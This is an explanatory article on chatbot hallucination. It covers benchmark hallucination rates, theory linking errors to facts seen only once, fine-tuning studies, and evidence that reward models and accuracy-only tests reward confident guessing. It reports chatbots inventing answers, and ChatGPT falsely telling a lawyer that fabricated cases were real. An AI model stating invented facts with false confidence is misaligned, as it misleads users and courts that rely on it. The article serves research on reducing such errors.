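# Hallucination and confident fabrication in chatbots trained with human feedback: causes and remedies

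## What counts as a hallucination, and how often do chatbots produce one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They use a large language model, a neural network that learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Sometimes they present a plausible but false statement as fact, which is usually called a hallucination. For example, a chatbot may give a false birthday for someone whose birthday never appeared in the training text, or cite a court case that nobody ever brought.

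In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" It stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing genomes. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the letters, and said the fund was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. If the chatbots had picked up a mistake from a web page, at least two of them would probably have agreed. Three unrelated answers suggest that the chatbots made them up. Any of them could have said that it did not know, or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

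Repeating a common misconception is different from inventing an answer. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (GPT-3, a leading model of the time, warned of arthritis.) The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. That makes sense if the errors came from the training text, since a model that better predicts what people write also better reproduces their mistakes. TruthfulQA was a standard test of truthfulness for some years, but it is little help in measuring fabrications such as an invented expansion of PGGB. A developer could in principle find and filter out the training data behind a false belief about knuckles, but an invented expansion has no such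 source.

Not everyone accepts the word "hallucination". In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model answering a question perceives nothing. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for false memories that patients produce with no intent to deceive. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Bartak (2026) goes further in *Stop Calling It Hallucination. It's Lying*, arguing that a clinical word for an involuntary symptom misleads users about what they should do. Bartak accepts the technical objection about intent but thinks it does not justify keeping "hallucination". The objection still seems a good reason to avoid "lying" as a general label, because a liar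 believes the statement is false, and nothing in the PGGB answers shows that any of the models had the right expansion and withheld it. The other terms are harder to choose between because each reflects a guess about the cause, which is a gap in memory for "confabulation" and training that rewarded sounding right for "bullshit".

### How developers train a chatbot

Training runs in stages, and a false answer could come from any of them. It begins with next-word prediction. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to increase

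$$\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

the log-probability of each token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. The product is a base model, and all it does is continue text. Kalai and colleagues use the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" to illustrate what follows from this. A base model will probably complete it with a date, whether or not the right date was in the training data, because dates are what come after such words.

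Supervised fine-tuning turns this text-continuing model into one that answers questions. People write example answers to a range of requests, though other models now write many of them too. The model trains to imitate these answers, usually with the same next-word objective. It learns from them how to format a helpful reply and how often to say it doesn't know.

Imitation only goes so far, since it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Developers therefore collect comparisons: annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. In the common version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

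$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a large lead for A means near-certainty.

During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, because otherwise the process tends to find strange text that the reward model overrates. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described this sequence in their 2022 InstructGPT paper, and developers of later chatbots have added further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

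### Calibration and abstention

Whether a model has learned a fact is separate from whether it answers a question about it, and two concepts help distinguish them. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and correctness. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a percentage it states when asked. A model can be well calibrated without much knowledge. For example, if it gives 20% confidence to each of its answers about obscure birthdays and one in five is right, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions even though most of its answers are wrong.

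Calibration also does not make a model abstain, which means declining to answer with a response such as "I don't know". Whether a model should abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold drops to zero and the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy tests encourage hallucination in this way. The right threshold also varies with the subject, and they point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

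### Accuracy and hallucination rate

There is no single number for how often chatbots hallucinate, partly because different measures use different denominators. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. The hallucination rate considers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

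*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognizes the limits of its knowledge. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to the test's web page, a program built on a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100, adding points for right answers, subtracting points for wrong ones and giving none for abstentions.

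The most accurate model can also have a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, at its release in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 6. The 86% therefore means that GPT-5.5 usually answered even when it lacked the fact, not that 86% of its answers were false. On the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of 50%.

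MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on a September 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. This means it gave a wrong answer to about one in a hundred of the questions it failed to get right. A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question, so the rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy.

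OpenAI had seen the same pattern in its own testing a year before GPT-5.5. The system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reports results on PersonQA, the company's internal set of questions about public figures. The o3 model got 59% of the questions right, up from 47% for the older o1, but it also fabricated answers to 33%, about twice o1's 16%. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both counts, with 36% right and 48% fabricated. (OpenAI called the fabricated share a hallucination rate, but it appears to be a share of all questions, and so an error rate.) OpenAI attributed the pattern to o3 making more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. This is consistent with the results, since o1 left more than a third of the questions without a right or wrong answer and o3 left only 8%.

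Ranking models by accuracy alone can put a model that makes more errors ahead of one that makes fewer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, a later model that made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

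### The newest models

Results for the models of autumn 2026 are mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, had the highest accuracy it had measured until then, 67.2% against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave roughly two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, and the two models' overall scores were level.

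OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, is evidence that this trade-off is avoidable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for the model, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose 4 points.

In October the company replaced the test with a harder version. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. At the start of November, before the release of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was still the most accurate,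 at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

The table converts the published figures into counts per 100 questions. Some counts in the two rows for version 1.1 are approximate because they were calculated from the net score.

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (v1) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
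| Claude Fable 5 (v1) | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 and makes less than a quarter as many errors, because it abstains on more than a third of the test. Gemini 4 Argon must abstain even more often. Its hallucination rate is 4% and its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly. Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the user.

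These figures don't measure how often chatbots hallucinate in daily use. The questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer them without tools, whereas many chatbots can search the web. Another language model grades the answers. Hallucination rates are also much lower when the model is given the facts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara on which models summarise a text they are given. The rates there are 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

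### Invented cases in court

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit in a New York federal court over an injury on a flight. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research. When he asked it whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and that they could be found in legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

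Such filings have since become common. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One brought a penalty of more than $110,000 for 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The count deserves some caution because it is second-hand and Voss may have confused two models in the same article. The article gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis lists 11% for that model at its high setting and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

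Even an exact count of court filings with hallucinated citations would not show that models are getting worse. The count rises when more lawyers use chatbots and when more judges and opponents check citations, and it includes filings that lawyers prepared with older or cheaper models.

Courts and tribunals have also held companies liable for false statements by their chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich found Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court treated the statements as Google's own.

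## Why do models state false facts in the first place?

A base model states false facts partly because its training text leaves many facts out, while next-word prediction still pushes it to complete a sentence with something definite. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this claim in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and again in their 2026 paper on accuracy tests. The proof holds even if the training text contains no errors. Supervised fine-tuning may make the problem worse by training the model to answer questions whose answers it hasn't learned, though the evidence for this is more contested.

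### Generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

Writing only valid statements should be at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone who can do the first ought to be able to do the second. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning any language model into a classifier.

Take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into valid statements $V$ and errors $E$. The training text contains only valid ones. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are random errors. A language model assigns a probability $\hat p(x)$ to every statement $x$, so it can take this test by labelling $x$ valid whenever $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let $\text{err}$ be the share of errors among the statements it generates. Then

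$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof only needs to consider the two ways of mislabelling a statement:

- Suppose the classifier labels an error as valid. That error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
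- Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share $b$ of the training text, and so $b/2$ of the test. Up to the miscalibration $\delta$, the model must also generate below-threshold statements with probability $b$. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most $|V|$ valid statements and each has probability at most $1/|E|$ here. The rest, at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$, are errors.

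Adding the two cases gives the bound. To check it, suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday but always answers. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half and the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A model guessing at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

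The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, as we can expect it to be in a base model. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all above-threshold statements by some factor and then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. They show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor. If $\delta$ were far from zero, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should already have produced it.

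### Facts that appear only once

How large the error rate has to be depends on how hard the classification is. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. A birthday doesn't, because nothing else about a person indicates the date. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with something one could count in the training data, the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With $N$ training examples and at least 99% probability,

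$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday).

So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms subtract half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 19% wrong. With only a million, they would subtract about 12 points in total, so the rule of thumb is accurate only when there is a lot of data.

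The bound holds even for a model that remembers every fact it has seen only once, because those facts are used to estimate how much is missing from the data. The idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday mentions are of this kind, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and for those it can only guess. Nearly all country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

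Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a model that produces statements without a prompt and cannot abstain. The newer proof adds prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid response. According to this proof, putting plenty of "I don't know" into the training text, an obvious reply to the older theorem, isn't enough to prevent hallucination. A calibrated model abstains roughly as often as the text does, and the people who wrote the text knew many things that the model doesn't.

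Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on facts about films. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 statements and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. (False statements could rise only half as much without violating the bound because the models also became less calibrated.) They then deliberately made these models and fine-tuned language models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. Repeating as little as 5% cut false statements by up to 40% without loss of accuracy.

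*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) gives a more basic condition for hallucination than calibration. The paper uses "innovation" for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, everything in the training data is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. A model that innovates will also almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. On this view, repeating examples helps because it keeps the model closer to statements it has seen. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that a model could work out, such as the sum of two large numbers.

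### Limits of the proof

A model that answers everything with "I don't know" never makes an error. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text contains answers to 90% of the questions, for example, $\delta$ is 0.9 and the bound drops to zero or below. So the proof is about base models, and Kalai and colleagues write that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The proof doesn't explain why a chatbot still invents answers when its developers could have trained it to abstain.

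The singleton bound also doesn't explain invented references. A published paper tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, so few real references should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network is a poor way to store references compared with a database of titles. Their example of a poor model is an old type that uses only the previous two words to predict the next. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The mathematics is sound, but this explanation is weaker than the one for birthdays, because almost any error could be attributed to a poor model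 afterwards and there is no equivalent of the singleton rate to count beforehand.

### Schulman's account of fine-tuning

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued that supervised fine-tuning can itself teach a model to make things up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he pictured the base model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn that graph into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to report what it has. Now suppose the data includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", but the film never came up in the original training text. The model then learns to guess a title it has no basis for, even though the example answer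 is true.

Annotators can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one.

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument. Let $h$ be information that the person giving the demonstration has and the model lacks. The best the model can do in imitating that person's answer $x$ is

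$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

which is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then acting as though the guess had been observed. The person sounded sure because they knew, and the model copies how sure they sounded.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that this does harm only if the model generalises, as developers want it to, rather than just memorising that one question and answer. A reader replied that the argument seems to assume that fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone, and asked why, if training updates the whole network, the model wouldn't just learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have done from the original text.

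### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this question on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short questions built from the Wikidata database. To find out which facts the model already had, they prompted it with each question 10 times, using a different set of worked examples each time, and collected its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They used the results to sort the facts into four categories.

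| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, a random sample sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

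They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and tested it on separate questions. The model did learn the new facts, as the objection to Schulman's argument predicts, but much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to its accuracy. After 50 passes it had memorised all the examples and its accuracy was lower, especially where the share of Unknown examples was high.

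A simple formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and each $N$ counts the examples of that kind that the model has fitted so far. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of it should cost about 4 points. In the experiment accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8%.

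That is a modest loss for an artificially long training run, but the loss was much larger when Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on Unknown questions. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which it had answered correctly every time before fine-tuning, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% once it had memorised the training set. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues read this as support for Schulman, suggesting that the model had picked up a general habit of answering regardless of what it knew.

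Developers can therefore stop training early, before the model has fitted many of the unfamiliar examples, or filter those examples out, which did not reduce accuracy in this study. But a model that trains on many tasks at once may have no single good stopping point, and identifying the unfamiliar examples took 170 answers per question. The study also covers only one model and short answers, and nobody has an equally clear way to tell whether a long essay contains an unfamiliar fact.

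### New facts can overwrite old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, suspected a different cause of the same damage, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models, and again found that learning new facts lowered scores on known facts outside the training set by about 15 points. If interference is the cause, the drop should depend on what the new facts are about. Their subject shouldn't matter if the model has just learned to answer whether or not it knows, and only their number should matter if it is running out of capacity.

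To separate these explanations, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names that recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After learning a million places with recombined names, it had lost 39 points on real places it used to get right. With random identifiers, it lost between 0 and 4 points at every scale up to a million places.

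Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. They measured how closely the base model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities. For 10,000 new facts, the loss rose steadily with this resemblance, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for the partly randomized names and 10.3 for the intact ones.

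They explain this by treating the model's memory as a table of associations, in which each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$ and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle ,$$

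where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The second factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the names have similar representations, while a random identifier has little overlap with Milan and barely moves it.

One remedy is self-distillation. Developers first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy of it. They then train it on known and new facts together, penalising it when its output probabilities drift from those of the frozen copy. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the network's weights directly worked much less well. If developers don't need to add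 facts, they can train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words. The model then learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones, compared with 78% under ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation also helped on a more realistic task. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the score fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning but only 1.7 with self-distillation, which did not reduce answer quality.

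There may be more than one mechanism, though. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on made-up biographies and found that new facts weakened the models' attention to the person named in the question. The effect was worst when every example of one kind of fact, such as people's university subjects, was new. Even a few such examples then did a lot of damage, but mixing in known examples of the same kind reduced it. This looks more like a learned habit than overwriting, because training doesn't reinforce attention to a name that never helps predict the answer. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored much of the lost attention and accuracy.

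### Does overwriting refute Schulman?

Kaplan and colleagues' result is strong evidence against using Schulman's idea to explain why fine-tuned models get *known* facts wrong. The random identifiers gave the model just as much practice in answering questions about things it had never encountered, but did it very little harm.

But Schulman's claim was about questions the model can't answer. Kaplan and colleagues exclude these questions because they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues did test Unknown questions, but accuracy on those never exceeded about 3%, and accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has become more willing to guess. A habit of always answering would also do no harm on familiar questions, which the model should answer. Testing Schulman's claim would require counting how often the model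 abstains on unfamiliar questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on trivia questions. For one version, they gave the correct answer to every question. For another, they changed the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know". On new questions, as topics became less familiar, the first version gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more often. A further version saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions were unrelated to how familiar the topic was.

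In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues arranged the data so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C. The fine-tuned model then tended to pick B or C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was. When a model can't learn the answers to a group of questions, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. If those answers are always confident and specific, the model's answers to similar questions will be too.

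This supports Schulman's account where it was meant to apply. However, Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, and a base model already tends to complete "was born on" with a date. Fine-tuning on correct answers may therefore preserve a habit of guessing more than it creates one. In either case, self-distillation is unlikely to remove the habit. The frozen copy in Kaplan and colleagues' method has trained only on questions that come with answers, so staying close to it doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know".

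## Do human feedback and grading teach chatbots to answer when unsure?

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions even when it never learned the answers. RLHF comes afterwards and could correct this, because it rewards the model for its own answers instead of showing it someone else's. The model would learn to abstain if raters preferred "I don't know" to an invented answer, but it would learn to guess if they preferred a confident guess.

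### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets of chosen and rejected answers used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common among the rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters therefore penalized expressions of doubt but did not favor emphatic certainty over plain statements.

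These differences are small, and hedged answers may have lost partly because people tend to hedge when they are wrong. The reward model's scores differed much more. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The usual preference formula predicts from a gap of 5.9 points that a person would pick the plain version 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the datasets show. The exact scores deserve little weight because the reward model had learned from complete answers, but the gap must come from the wording, since the openings contained no answer to judge.

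Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with complete answers. They added a line to each answer in a standard test of reward models, stating a confidence between 0 and 10. When two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one that stated higher confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. When the bad answer of a pair stated high confidence and the good one stated low confidence, the reward models scored the bad answer higher much more often than before the lines were added.

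Reinforcement learning passes this bias on to the chatbot. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after answering multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuned models gave a wide range of ratings, while versions trained further on human preferences gave mostly high ones. The researchers then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same prompts. The new chatbots were better calibrated than those trained with the original reward model, and about as accurate. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that the reward causes overconfidence. However, the study measured only confidence ratings in two small models, and a model that gives inflated ratings does not necessarily invent more facts.

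Users may also trust plain statements as much as ones that express certainty, so a false answer can mislead them without including "I'm certain." Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the start of a chatbot's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged ones only about 10% of the time.

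Both studies are dated, since they tested models from 2023 and 2024. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found overconfident wording in five languages, but they tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, which are also old, and did not study raters. When they prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence, 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% of those in Mandarin were wrong. These three studies do not establish what raters reward in late 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon often declines to answer, which suggests that a developer can now train a leading chatbot without teaching it to answer everything.

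### Calibration before and after post-training

Other evidence comes from comparing a model's calibration before and after post-training, which covers all the training stages after next-word prediction. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options. The researchers also had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "true" was close to the share of answers that were right.

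OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that next-word prediction, unlike preference training, uses a "proper" loss, which is lowest when the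 model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Even an unbiased reward would stop a model's probabilities from matching how often its answers are right, so this mismatch does not show that human feedback destroys a model's sense of what it knows. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time, answer B is right 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Next-word training would teach the model to give A a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning would push that probability towards 100%, because always choosing A earns the most reward. The model would then be badly overconfident, although no rater preferred confidence and it would still pick the better answer.

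The original information may also survive training with human feedback. A language model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. If training triples the gap between two scores, a 60–40 split becomes 77–23, and dividing the scores by three restores the original split. This division is called a temperature adjustment. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, but that a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

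A chatbot that learns to abstain becomes less calibrated in the sense used in the proof about base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that is right every time would have the worst possible calibration if it stated 0% confidence in each answer. The GPT-4 result therefore shows that post-training changed the model's probabilities, but not that it made the model fabricate more.

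### Tests that reward guessing

Testing encourages chatbots to guess, as human raters do. Developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, most of which measure the share of right answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero on such a test, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

To see how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave minimal credit. It uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply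 with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

Ranking models by accuracy can make an improvement look like a decline. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that errors fell from 44% of questions to 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the change.

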